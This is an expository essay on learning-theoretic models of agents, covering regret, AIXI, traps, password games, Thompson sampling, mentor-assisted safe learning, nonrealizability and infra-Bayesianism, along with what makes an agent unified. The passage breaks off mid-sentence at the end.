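# Learning-theoretic models of agency and when a general agent counts as unified

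## What does it mean to model an agent as a learner?

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies what a system can come to know or do well from data. An agent's data depend on what it does, so a robot that never opens a door gets no evidence about the room behind it. The theory therefore models an agent as a system that starts out ignorant of its environment, acts, observes the results, and eventually does nearly as well as if it had known the environment from the start. Its theorems concern how close the agent can get to that level of performance, how long this takes, and in which environments it is possible.

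The same mathematics bears on whether something is one agent or several. People often describe a firm, a government or even a single human mind as a collection of parts with their own beliefs and goals. A general agent, meaning one that copes with many different environments, might likewise be made up of sub-agents, or it might be unified. It is hard to argue about which is true without an exact definition of "agent".

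### The interaction loop

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), sets out the standard model. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward (a number that reflects how well things are going). The history is the full list of actions and percepts so far. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are the motor commands and data packets it sends, and the observations come from cameras and other sensors.

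Two functions drive the loop. A policy $\pi$ takes a history and returns a probability for each possible next action. An environment $\nu$ takes a history and an action, and returns a probability for each possible percept. Multiplying these together step by step gives the probability of any whole history:

$$\nu^\pi(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid \text{history before } k)\;\nu(e_k\mid \text{history before } k,\ a_k)$$

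The agent also needs something to aim at. A utility function gives every history a number, and the agent tries to make the expected value of that number as high as possible. In reinforcement learning, the field that studies agents of this type, the number is usually a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less:

$$U=(1-\gamma)\,(r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2r_2+\dots)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps $U$ between 0 and 1 when every reward is in that range. A $\gamma$ close to 1 spreads the weight over many steps. The first 459 steps carry 99% of the weight at $\gamma=0.99$, compared with about the first 4,600 at $\gamma=0.999$. We write $\mathrm{EU}^\pi_\nu$ for the expected utility of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$.

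The model separates the agent from the world, and the two interact only through actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and points out that it fits a chess program much better than it fits a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on. The separation also means that the formulas describe nothing inside the agent except its policy.

### Prior, Bayes-optimality and regret

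An ignorant agent has a set of hypotheses about which environment it is in. Its prior $w$ gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a weight $w(\nu)$ before any observation, with the weights adding up to 1. As percepts arrive, Bayes's rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then rescales. A policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility on average over the prior:

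$$\pi_{\text{Bayes}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\mathrm{EU}^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Such a policy will experiment, but only as far as the information can be expected to pay for itself.

An average can hide a disaster in the one environment the agent is really in. The usual measure of performance in a particular environment is regret. Vanessa Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the expected utility of the best policy for that environment minus the expected utility of the agent's own policy:

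$$\mathrm{Reg}^{\pi}_{\nu}=\max_{\pi'}\mathrm{EU}^{\pi'}_{\nu}-\mathrm{EU}^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Regret compares an agent with the best policy for its environment, which assumes knowledge of the environment from the start. A learner can't match that policy from the first step, and can only hope that the loss from its early ignorance becomes negligible over a long enough life. A class of environments is learnable if a single rule, which picks a policy for each $\gamma$, makes regret per step tend to zero in every environment in the class. The policy has to vary with $\gamma$ because an agent with a hundred steps ahead of it should experiment less than one with a million. If utility is a sum of rewards over $T$ steps, the condition is that total regret grows more slowly than $T$. Kosoy takes vanishing regret per step to be the formal meaning of "the agent learns the environment".

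If some policy can learn a class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy learns it too, provided its prior gives every environment in the class some weight. Learning a class requires regret to tend to zero in every environment, while Bayes-optimality only minimizes average regret over the prior. But if some policy learns the class, its average regret tends to zero, and so does that of the Bayes-optimal policy, which is no larger. Since regret is never negative, the Bayes-optimal policy's regret in an environment with a tenth of the prior weight is at most ten times its average regret, so it also tends to zero. This argument does not apply to classes that no policy can learn, which are very common.

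### A worked case: two slot machines

The simplest learning problem of this type is the bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few slot machines, each with a fixed probability of paying out. For example, there might be two machines and two possible worlds. In world L, the left machine pays one coin on 60% of pulls and the right machine on 40%. In world R, these rates are reversed. An agent that knew which world it was in could earn 0.6 coins per pull on average.

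A policy of always pulling left has no regret in world L, but loses 0.2 coins per pull forever in world R. It does well in L only by luck, because it learns nothing in either world. A policy of tossing a fair coin before every pull loses 0.1 coins per pull on average in both worlds, so its regret after $T$ pulls is $0.1T$, which grows linearly with $T$.

Now suppose a Bayesian agent starts with even odds. A payout on the left or a blank on the right multiplies the odds in favour of L by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A blank on the left or a payout on the right divides them by 1.5. Both machines are equally informative, so the agent never gains extra knowledge by pulling the worse-looking one. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to pull the machine that currently looks better, choosing at random when the odds are even. In world L, each pull moves the odds the right way with probability 0.6 and the wrong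 way with probability 0.4. By the standard formulas for a random walk with drift, the agent can expect to make 5 pulls at even odds (half of them on the wrong machine) and 10 pulls while believing in the wrong world over an endless run. Each of these 12.5 wrong pulls loses 0.2 coins on average, so the total expected regret is 2.5 coins. By symmetry, it is the same in world R.

Regret usually keeps growing, but it stops here because this agent knew so much in advance. Suppose instead that it knows only that the payout rates differ by 0.2, not the rates themselves. It can try each machine $m$ times and then stay with the one that did better. Testing costs $0.2m$ coins. The chance of picking the wrong machine is at most $e^{-0.02m}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true mean. Setting $m=50\ln T$ makes that chance at most $1/T$, so total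 regret is at most about $10\ln T+0.2$.

| Pulls | Coin toss every time | Test, then commit (upper bound) | Bayes-optimal, two known worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 69 | under 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 92 | under 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 138 | under 2.5 |

Between the first row and the last, the number of pulls grows a thousandfold but the testing agent's regret bound only doubles, so the bound per pull falls from about 0.07 coins to about 0.00014. This result depends on mistakes doing little harm. It would no longer hold if one pull of the wrong lever could permanently jam both machines, which is called a trap.

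### AIXI

A learner can consider far more hypotheses than two worlds. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent whose hypotheses include every computable environment, so it can start in any of them.

A hypothesis, for AIXI, is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. The prior comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, and it is a formal version of Occam's razor. A program $\ell$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that every extra bit halves the weight. If two programs both fit everything seen so far, and one is ten bits shorter, it has 1,024 times the weight of the other. Updating works by elimination: any program whose output disagrees with the history drops out. Then AIXI plans ahead to some final step $m$ and takes the action with the highest expected total reward:

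$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\dots a_m)=e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that would output exactly these percepts in response to these actions. That total is the weight given to the reward of one possible future. The alternating sums and maxima then average over the possible percepts and choose the best action at each step, in the order the steps would happen. Hutter compares this to the minimax search of a game-playing program in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012).

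*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no other agent has higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. This does not mean that AIXI gets the highest reward in every environment, so calling it the best possible agent, as some people have, overstates the result. The prior also depends on the choice of programming language, because that choice determines which program counts as shortest. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a construction by Leike and Hutter in which a badly chosen language makes the agent believe that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. The agent therefore never departs from the policy and never discovers that its belief is wrong, even though it is Bayes-optimal throughout.

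AIXI also cannot be run, because some programs on the list never halt and no general method can identify them. Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI was more a definition than an algorithm, though a computation could approach it in the limit. The claim about the limit was slightly too strong. Leike proved that even in the limit, a computation can reach only policies within some fixed margin of AIXI, not AIXI itself.

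### What the learning-theoretic agenda wants

Kosoy, an independent researcher, takes AIXI as the starting point for a programme she calls the learning-theoretic agenda. She aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents (Kosoy, 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*). In an interview with Petillo, she described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of its world, and uses them to make long-term plans. She meant the description to cover humans and aliens as well as machines.

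Her motive is AI safety. She argues that a theory of agents could make it possible to prove that a design pursues the goals it should, or at least to reduce the question to a few well-tested conjectures, as cryptographers do. Experimenters could also use the theory to judge when a trend observed in today's systems should carry over to different ones. Even without any calculation, it would supply a useful vocabulary, just as "heat" and "entropy" help engine designers.

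Kosoy lists several ways in which AIXI falls short of such a theory. It does not account for the resources that computation uses. Its utility depends only on what it observes, whereas a person can care about how many people have malaria without ever seeing them. Its hypotheses describe the world from the agent's own point of view. Its prior covers only computable environments, which excludes any world that contains a second AIXI. Kosoy addresses problems of this type with infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis leaves part of the world unspecified. AIXI also describes an ideal agent, and is little help in recognising the imperfect ones that already exist.

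The gap closest to learning theory is the lack of guarantees for particular environments. Kosoy argues that we should want them because we live in one universe, and doing well on average across imaginary ones does not explain why intelligence works in this one. She adds that evolution shaped humans for gathering berries and running from lions, yet they went on to write code and design rockets, which hints at some guarantee that holds across environments. I would not put much weight on this evidence, though she claims only that it is a hint.

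 Evolution tried out a great many creatures, and it may simply have kept one whose built-in expectations happen to suit this universe, rockets included.

### Behaviour and structure

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also defines an agent as having learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. This definition does not require the agent to store the fact internally. Kosoy's informal description of an agent mentions models and plans, which are internal to the agent, whereas regret is a property of the policy alone.

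Very different mechanisms can implement the Bayes-optimal policy for the slot machines. One stores the odds between the two worlds and updates them by Bayes's rule. Another is a table that lists an action for every possible history. For twenty pulls the table needs about 367 billion rows, and no row contains anything like a belief. A third mechanism uses two clerks. The left clerk keeps a running score of payouts minus blanks on the left machine, the right clerk does the same for the right machine, and neither knows that the other machine exists. The mechanism pulls the machine with the higher score, or tosses a coin if the scores are equal.

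All three make the same choices with the same probabilities after every history, so they have the same expected regret of 2.5 coins. (The odds in favour of L are always 1.5^d, where d is the left clerk's score minus the right clerk's.) Leike remarks that he usually does not distinguish between agent and policy. Proving regret bounds does not require the distinction, but finding out what is inside an agent does. A limit on memory would rule out the table but not the clerks.

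### Two senses of "unified"

A system is unified in behaviour when it acts as if it had one utility function and one set of beliefs. It is unified in structure when, internally, it has one shared store of beliefs and one process for making choices.

A well-run committee can have the first property without the second. Suppose a doctor and a retired teacher decide on grants for a small charity. They draw on different experience and want different things, but they follow a standing rule that each scores every application out of ten and the money goes to the one with the highest average. The doctor gives a clinic 8 and a school 4, while the teacher gives the clinic 3 and the school 9. The averages are 5.5 and 6.5, so the school gets the grant. As long as the scores are honest and steady, an applicant who sees only the decisions could take them for those of a single donor who values the clinic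 at 5.5 and the school at 6.5, even though neither committee member holds that opinion.

The reverse also happens. A shopper with one memory and one decision process may choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, so that no single ranking of the drinks fits those choices.

This division is provisional, and both halves have problems. Unity in behaviour is too easy to achieve if any utility function will do, because, as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes, every policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. The definition therefore needs a limit on how contrived the utility function may be, which Kosoy's proposed agency measure is partly meant to provide. Unity in structure depends on what counts as one store, since someone could describe the two clerks' notebooks as a single notebook with two pages. A more useful test is whether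 evidence that reaches one part can change the judgement of another. The clerks fail this test because nothing that happens on the right machine changes the left clerk's score. The doctor and the teacher also fail if they score in separate rooms, but begin to pass if they compare notes before scoring.

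## Which guarantees can a general learner have?

Bayes-optimality guarantees only good average performance over the prior. Kosoy wants an upper limit on regret that holds in each environment in the class, which statisticians call a frequentist guarantee. This was easy to get for the slot machines, but there are serious obstacles to getting it for a general agent.

### Why an average may not be enough

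*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a third reason, which is that a theory of such guarantees would also be a theory of which facts an agent can learn and how much data it needs. For instance, anyone who wants a machine to learn human values has to know whether the available data would be enough within a practical time, and a statement about averages over hypothetical universes does not settle that.

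When Kosoy published the first version of her agenda in 2018, a commenter raised the objection about evolution mentioned earlier, that selection may just have kept a fairly simple prior that happens to suit our universe. An animal that planned with that prior would do well here, and not by coincidence, even if it did badly in most other worlds.

Kosoy replied that Bayesian agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds. Her example is an agent that never lifts its left arm because it finds it plausible that this would send it to hell. It is stuck in the same way as the AIXI with the badly chosen programming language, but the hell hypothesis is fairly simple, so even an ordinary preference for simplicity gives it real weight. She calls this "Bayesian paranoia" and suspects that rationality includes a certain amount of optimism. The scientists who first experimented with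 electricity and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, and going ahead served them well. Their success is weaker evidence for optimism than it seems, because nobody would have survived to report a case in which optimism ended the world.

The commenter conceded that selection can explain why an animal has its prior, but not why any simple prior works well in our universe. An agent with unlimited computing power could be born knowing physics, if physics is simple enough, but there is no similar argument for agents with limited computing power. Kosoy also had a practical reason for her view. As far as she knew, an agent could get close to Bayes-optimal with a feasible amount of computation only in certain learnable classes, though she had no proof that this holds in general. So the commenter showed that a creature can get by without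 a guarantee, but not why such creatures are possible at all.

### Traps

The simplest obstacle arises with only two worlds and one decision. An agent chooses between a red door and a green door, each leading to a room with no exit. In world 1, the room behind the red door pays one coin per step forever, and the room behind the green door never pays anything. In world 2, the rooms are swapped.

If a policy picks the red door with probability $p$, its expected regret over 1,000 steps is $1000(1-p)$ in world 1 and $1000p$ in world 2. These add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is 500 or more. The same argument works for any number of steps, so every policy has an expected regret of at least one half per step in at least one of the worlds, and the class is not learnable.

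The agent learns which world it is in after a single step, but by then it can no longer use the knowledge. Bayes-optimality doesn't help either, because at even odds every policy is Bayes-optimal. Both worlds are among AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI doesn't satisfy any regret bound over its own hypothesis class.

Traps are common. Jumping off a cliff is one, and so are many interactions between people, because, as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, other agents have memories. A shopkeeper who cheats a customer can't return to the state in which the customer trusted him. Even if he could erase the customer's memory, standard learning theory would break down in other ways.

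### Password games

Even without traps, learning can take impractically long, as Kosoy's next example shows. A terminal accepts a password of 20 binary digits, which the agent enters one at a time. If the password is wrong, the terminal returns to the start without showing which digits were wrong. Once the agent enters the right password, the terminal pays it one coin per step for as long as it stays logged in. No mistake does lasting damage, and someone who knew the password could get from any state of the game to any other in fewer than forty steps.

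There are $2^{20}$ possible passwords, or 1,048,576. An agent that tries them in order needs about 524,000 attempts on average, which is over ten million steps. Yet the password takes only 20 bits to write down, and the rules of the game add a small fixed number of bits.

This rules out a regret bound that looks very reasonable. Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, which measures how much there is to learn. Let $\tau$ be the diameter, meaning the average number of steps that the quickest route takes between the two states that lie farthest apart. One would hope for a bound of the form

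$$\text{regret after } T \text{ steps}\;\le\; C\,K^{\alpha}\,\tau^{\beta}\,T^{\delta}\qquad\text{with }\delta<1$$

for some constants $C$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$. The hope had some basis, because Russo and Van Roy had shown that regret in bandit problems grows only with the square root of the information in the prior.

The candidate bound $K\tau\sqrt T$ fails for a 40-bit password over $2^{40}$ steps, about 1.1 trillion. Here $K$ is about 40, $\tau$ is below 80 and $\sqrt T$ is about a million, so the bound would limit regret to roughly 3.4 billion coins. But each attempt takes 40 steps, so the agent can try at most 2.5% of the passwords. If the password is random, the agent has at least a 97.5% chance of earning nothing, while someone who knew the password would collect a coin at almost every step. The expected loss is over a trillion coins. With larger constants, the bound would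 still fail for longer passwords, because each extra bit doubles the loss but, for long enough passwords, less than doubles the bound.

A regret bound with a factor of $2^K$, where $K$ is the length of the environment's description in bits, can still hold. This is consistent with the earlier argument, which bounds regret in one environment by dividing average regret by that environment's prior weight, about $2^{-K}$ under an Occam prior. The factor is about a million for a 20-bit description and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for a 300-bit one.

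### The cost of planning

The agent also has to compute what to do. When the environment has no traps and few states, some algorithms come close to Bayes-optimal behavior in a reasonable time. With traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems, such as finding the best route for a delivery van with many stops, for which the running time of every known exact method grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. This holds even if the agent has only a few hypotheses, each of them deterministic and with few states.

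An agent that can undo its mistakes can act on one plausible hypothesis and revise it after seeing what happens, but an agent that can't has to plan its experiments in advance, because any one of them might make all the others impossible.

Cruder approximations may still be feasible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests choosing a baseline policy and asking what fraction of the Bayes-optimal policy's gain over that baseline a fast algorithm could achieve. Computer scientists have worked out such ratios for many NP-hard problems, though often only as conjectures. Kosoy leaves open whether planning with traps is harder than these problems, in which case she would expect less from the approach.

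### Worlds with a way back

Most regret bounds in reinforcement learning assume the traps away. They concern Markov decision processes, which are environments with a set of states where the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent must be able to get from every state to every other. Leike cites a bound by Auer and colleagues for this setting. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $\tau$, regret after $T$ steps is at most about

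$$\tau\,S\,\sqrt{A\,T}$$

up to constants and logarithms. No algorithm can guarantee regret below about $\sqrt{S\,A\,\tau\,T}$. The diameter appears in both formulas because it limits how long a mistake can cost the agent: after a wrong turn it needs up to $\tau$ steps to get back to where it wants to be.

For a world with ten states and four actions, the formulas give a rough estimate of how long an agent needs before its regret per step falls to 0.1.

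| Diameter | Steps that suffice (upper bound) | Steps that any algorithm needs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 million | 40,000 |
| 100 | 400 million | 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 40 billion | 4 million |

A world with ten states can have a diameter of 1,000 if a door in it opens only once in a thousand tries. As the chance of the door opening approaches zero, the diameter grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. A trap is the extreme case, in which the door never opens again.

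The assumption is plainly false of the real world. It is also stricter than necessary, because it applies to parts of the world that the agent can't affect. A burned-out star never returns to its earlier state, but the agent didn't cause this and loses nothing by having failed to prevent it. Someone who only predicts a sequence doesn't need to be able to return to earlier states either, since a wrong prediction doesn't change the sequence. Kosoy therefore proposes splitting the state into a background, which evolves regardless of what the agent does, and a foreground that the agent can influence. Only the foreground would then need a small diameter. She offers this as a research direction and has not proved such a bound.

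### Doing as well as one still can

Another response is to ignore past mistakes. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent's future reward with the most that any agent could get, given everything that has already happened, and requires the gap to tend to zero in every environment in the class. Traps no longer count against the agent, because an agent in the room without reward is doing as well as any agent could there. Every policy for the two doors meets this standard, so it is a much weaker requirement than small regret.

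Bayes-optimal agents fail even this test if their hypotheses include every computable environment. Leike presents a proof by Laurent Orseau, who calls the problem the "good enough effect". The agent can stay where it is for half a coin per step, or it can explore a corridor that pays nothing for so long that exploring uses up nearly all the future reward the agent cares about. After some fruitless trips, the agent settles for the half coin and never explores again. It does the same in an environment that is identical up to that moment but where the corridor then leads to a full coin per step, so from then on it gets half of what it could have had. The earlier result that a Bayes-optimal policy learns every learnable class does not apply here, because the class of all computable environments is not learnable.

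An agent that explores more can pass. In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that the agent's expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment in its class of hypotheses, provided the class is countable. The idea is clearest for deterministic environments. Some hypotheses lead to policies that are good in the true environment anyway. Others predict too much reward, so the agent acts on them, gets less than they predict and drops them. Hypotheses that predict too little reward are harder to rule out, since acting on them may produce exactly the poor results they predict. But every so often the agent draws a good hypothesis instead and refutes the pessimistic ones by getting more reward than they allow.

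The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward early on. For example, an agent might have 100 pulls to use on 101 slot machines. The first machine always pays 0.99 coins, one of the other hundred always pays a full coin, and the rest pay nothing. The Bayes-optimal policy stays with the first machine and loses one coin in total compared with always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling tries the others one by one until it finds the best, which takes about 50 pulls and loses about 50 coins.

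Leike also gave conditions under which asymptotic optimality implies small regret. The environment must be recoverable, meaning that an agent that behaves as badly as possible until some late time and then switches to the best policy can expect nearly as much reward from then on as one that behaved well throughout. With that assumption and a well-behaved discount function, regret per step tends to zero for every agent that is asymptotically optimal in this sense, including Thompson sampling. The result covers environments in which the agent sees only part of the state, so it applies well beyond the cases in the table above. But recoverability is a mild condition only for agents whose discount function makes them look further ahead as time passes. With a fixed $\gamma$ of 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred steps away count for very little, so an agent that needs 300 steps to recover loses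 most of what it values.

### Known safe actions and mentors

Neither of these remedies helps an agent that has to act among real traps. It needs some knowledge that it did not get by trying things out. Kosoy proposes starting with a few actions known to be safe. The agent may discover by using them that other actions are safe too, and those may reveal still more. Someone crossing a frozen lake can do this by testing the ice one pace ahead with a stick and moving only where it holds.

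The guarantee would then compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent could have discovered to be safe, which is a lower standard. If a strip of ice can't be tested from the near side, the comparison excludes whatever lies beyond it, even if the ice would have held. There is also a technical difficulty, because an agent with a rich prior can almost never be certain that an action is safe. It therefore discovers safe actions only approximately, and Kosoy thinks that optimality guarantees for agents that sometimes take a risk are likely to be intractable.

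The agent could also avoid the problem of the two worlds by asking a mentor which room gives the reward before it chooses a door. In Kosoy's 2019 paper on delegative reinforcement learning, cited above for its definition of regret, the agent can hand individual decisions to an adviser. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger result for an agent that can consult a mentor and apply what it has learned in one state to similar ones. The paper proves that both the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the number of steps, in Markov decision processes that can contain irreversible changes and infinitely many states.

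Slow growth in the number of questions matters as much as slow growth in regret. An agent that asked at every step would be safe but would have learned nothing. If, for example, the number of questions grew like the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 1,000 times in its first million steps and only 9,000 times in the next 99 million. Plaut and colleagues suggest that theirs may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded world where mistakes can be permanent. The agent needs a mentor who already knows the answers. Similar states must also have similar dangers, or applying a lesson from one place could kill the agent in another. Both conditions hold fairly well for a human child but are harder to meet for an agent that goes where no mentor has been.

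### Structure and luck

Mentors and safe actions don't make passwords easier to guess. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* discusses work by Ronca and De Giacomo, who avoid the problem by assuming that an agent acting at random would have a good chance of reaching every state. This assumption excludes the terminal, where a random attempt succeeds once in a million tries, but it also excludes many ordinary tasks, such as building a radio, where connecting parts at random is very unlikely to work.

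Kosoy's own idea starts from an oddity in the definition of regret. An agent with 1,048,576 hypotheses, one for each password, will have large regret, because the best policy for each hypothesis logs in immediately. If we replace them with the single hypothesis that the terminal picks a password at random when the game begins, the agent faces the same probabilities and the same behaviour is Bayes-optimal. But its regret drops to zero, because even the best policy for this hypothesis has to search for the password.

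Regret therefore depends on which uncertainties we count as things to learn and which we count as luck. We could likewise treat the two doors as one world with a coin toss in it, and ending up in the wrong room would then be bad luck rather than regret. If we did this to every uncertainty, all Bayes-optimal agents would have zero regret and the guarantee would be meaningless, so we need a reason other than convenience for where we draw the line.

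To draw it, Kosoy borrows a notion called sophistication from algorithmic statistics. Any description of an environment can be split into a program and the data that the program reads, with the total kept close to the shortest possible length. The sophistication $P$ is the length of the shortest program that allows this. It measures how much structure there is to find, and the remaining $K-P$ bits are random detail. In the password game, the program contains the rules of the terminal and the data contain the password, so nearly everything beyond the rules is random. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound that is polynomial in $P$ and exponential only in $K-P$, roughly

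$$P^{\alpha}\;2^{\eta(K-P)}\;\tau^{\beta}\;T^{\delta}$$

where $\eta$ is another constant. Take $\eta=1$ and an environment that needs 1,000 bits to describe. If only ten of those bits are random, the exponential factor is about 1,000. If only ten of them are structure, the factor has nearly 300 digits. A learner of this kind could master a complicated world that follows rules, and would still have to guess passwords by brute force.

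Nobody has proved this bound. For prediction alone, *Stringological Sequence Prediction I* gives algorithms that are efficient in time and memory and make few mistakes on sequences with short descriptions of certain kinds. One measure of description length is the size of the smallest straight-line program, a list of instructions without loops in which each line joins together earlier ones. Such a program can produce a sequence of two million letters in about 20 lines by starting with "ab" and doubling it 20 times. Efficient algorithms are possible because these classes of sequences are much narrower than AIXI's class, which covers every program. The setting also has no actions, and therefore no traps, so it leaves out much of the problem of agency.

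### What "general" can mean

An agent can't have small regret in every environment, as the two doors show. Leike proved that we also can't rank agents by calling one better than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In any class that contains all computable environments, no policy is better than any other in this sense. For any policy and a supposedly better rival, there is some history after which the rival is less likely to take a certain action than the original policy is. An environment can reproduce this history, then pay one coin per step forever if the agent takes that action and nothing forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse there than the original. This argument applies to every policy, including the policy of doing nothing.

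Weighting the environments by a prior restores a ranking, but the ranking then depends on the prior. Leike gives an example in which AIXI predicts binary digits and earns a coin for each correct prediction. With an unfortunate prior, it follows a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than random guessing. He concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Anyone who claims that an agent is general should therefore specify a class of environments. The agent is general over that class if its regret per step tends to zero in every member, and the claim is stronger if the class is rich and regret falls quickly. Richness is hard to achieve because even ten objects with ten possible conditions each have ten billion joint states, so an algorithm whose bound grows with the number of states is of little use in an ordinary kitchen. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*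 calls for a class that is rich enough to model the real world, favours simple descriptions and still allows feasible planning and learning. When Kosoy wrote it in 2023, the classes with known algorithms were not rich enough, and most did not favour simple descriptions.

Two specialist agents can each have a guarantee for their own world even though no possible agent has the guarantee for both worlds. For example, an agent that always takes the red door is perfect in world 1, and one that always takes the green door is perfect in world 2, but no agent is good in both. Whether a learner can cover several domains depends on whether it can find out which one it is in before making an irreversible choice.

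All of these guarantees assume that the true environment belongs to the class. This assumption usually fails for an agent that is a small part of its world and can't hold a full description of it.

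## How can an agent learn when the true world is not among its hypotheses?

Learning theorists call a problem nonrealizable when the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses. The Bayesian agent from the slot machine example considers only world L (left machine better) and world R (right machine better), so neither hypothesis is true if the left machine is better at first but the owner swaps the two after 10,000 pulls. By the time of the swap, the odds in favour of L are about $1.5^{2000}$ to 1, and contrary evidence lowers them only as fast as earlier evidence raised them. The agent therefore stays with the wrong machine for about another 10,000 pulls and loses about 2,000 coins, compared with 2.5 coins when one of its hypotheses is true.

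If both machines pay on exactly half of all pulls, the odds never settle. After 10,000 pulls they typically favor one world or the other by something like $1.5^{100}$ to 1, so the agent is almost certain of something false, and later it will be almost certain of the opposite.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a Bayesian agent still predicts tolerably when the true world is not among its hypotheses. Suppose we measure loss in bits of surprise, so that an event adds three bits if the forecaster gave it a probability of 1/8. Whatever happens, the agent's total loss exceeds that of any one hypothesis by at most a fixed amount, which is ten bits for a hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1,024. But this bound guarantees little if all the hypotheses predict poorly. The agent's beliefs can also oscillate forever, and its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad.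 The optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability, meaning that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses.

### Why more hypotheses don't solve it

We could add the hypothesis that the owner swaps the machines, but nobody can list everything an owner might do. Gelb (2025) notes in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that no prior can treat every environment as possible.

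*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that an agent can get close to Bayes-optimal behaviour only if it can find a good policy for each of its hypotheses, which usually means that it can simulate each one. But the real world contains the agent's own computer, so a full simulation of the world would have to include the agent simulating the world, and so on without end.

Other agents make this problem worse because they can react to what the agent believes. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. No map can be right if the builders will look at it and then build the road differently.

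In game theory this is the "grain of truth" problem. Kalai and Lehrer raised it in 1993, asking whether players can learn about each other if each starts by giving some weight to what the other really does. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of a game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may fall outside it, and if Bob uses one that does, Alice's assumption about him is false. Making the class bigger doesn't help if the learning strategy grows more complex along with it.

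*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, avoids this problem with a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the same device. A program could ask the oracle to predict the program's own output and then do the opposite, so the oracle answers at random in such cases to avoid a contradiction. The paper uses the oracle to define a class of environments that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for that same class, so Bayesian agents can assign some probability to each other's true behaviour. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) builds on this approach to prove that Bayesian players of a known repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy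 alone. It also proves that players who use Thompson sampling do so even when the game is unknown.

These agents need unlimited computing power and must all use the same oracle, although many different reflective oracles exist. For example, two agents who meet in a narrow corridor can avoid a collision by both stepping left or both stepping right. If their oracles select different solutions, they collide even though each follows its own oracle correctly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that a shared oracle amounts to central coordination of the agents' designs. This objection seems fair for agents with separate origins but weaker for sub-agents inside one system, which might well share a component. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the grain of truth problem open, because they want a general and natural class of strategies that contains its own learner.

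### Hypotheses that leave things open

Learning theory usually handles nonrealizability with "agnostic" guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and only require the learner to do about as well as the best strategy in some class. This works well for simple prediction but poorly for agents. Kosoy and Pathak point out that in bandit problems regret can grow with the square root of the number of strategies, so a class of a million strategies can multiply it by a thousand. For infinite classes, such guarantees are often impossible.

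Kosoy and Alex Appel first set out an alternative, infra-Bayesianism, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). It lets a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. For example, "A lorry arrives every Monday" can be exactly true of a world that is far too complicated to simulate, and an agent can use it to plan deliveries. Formally, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which a lorry arrives every Monday. This set is convex, meaning that any weighted mixture of two members is also a member. A closed convex set of distributions is called a credal set. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy traced the idea to imprecise probability theory, which mainly decision theorists and economists had used before.

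The agent ranks policies by what each would earn under the least favourable distribution in the set:

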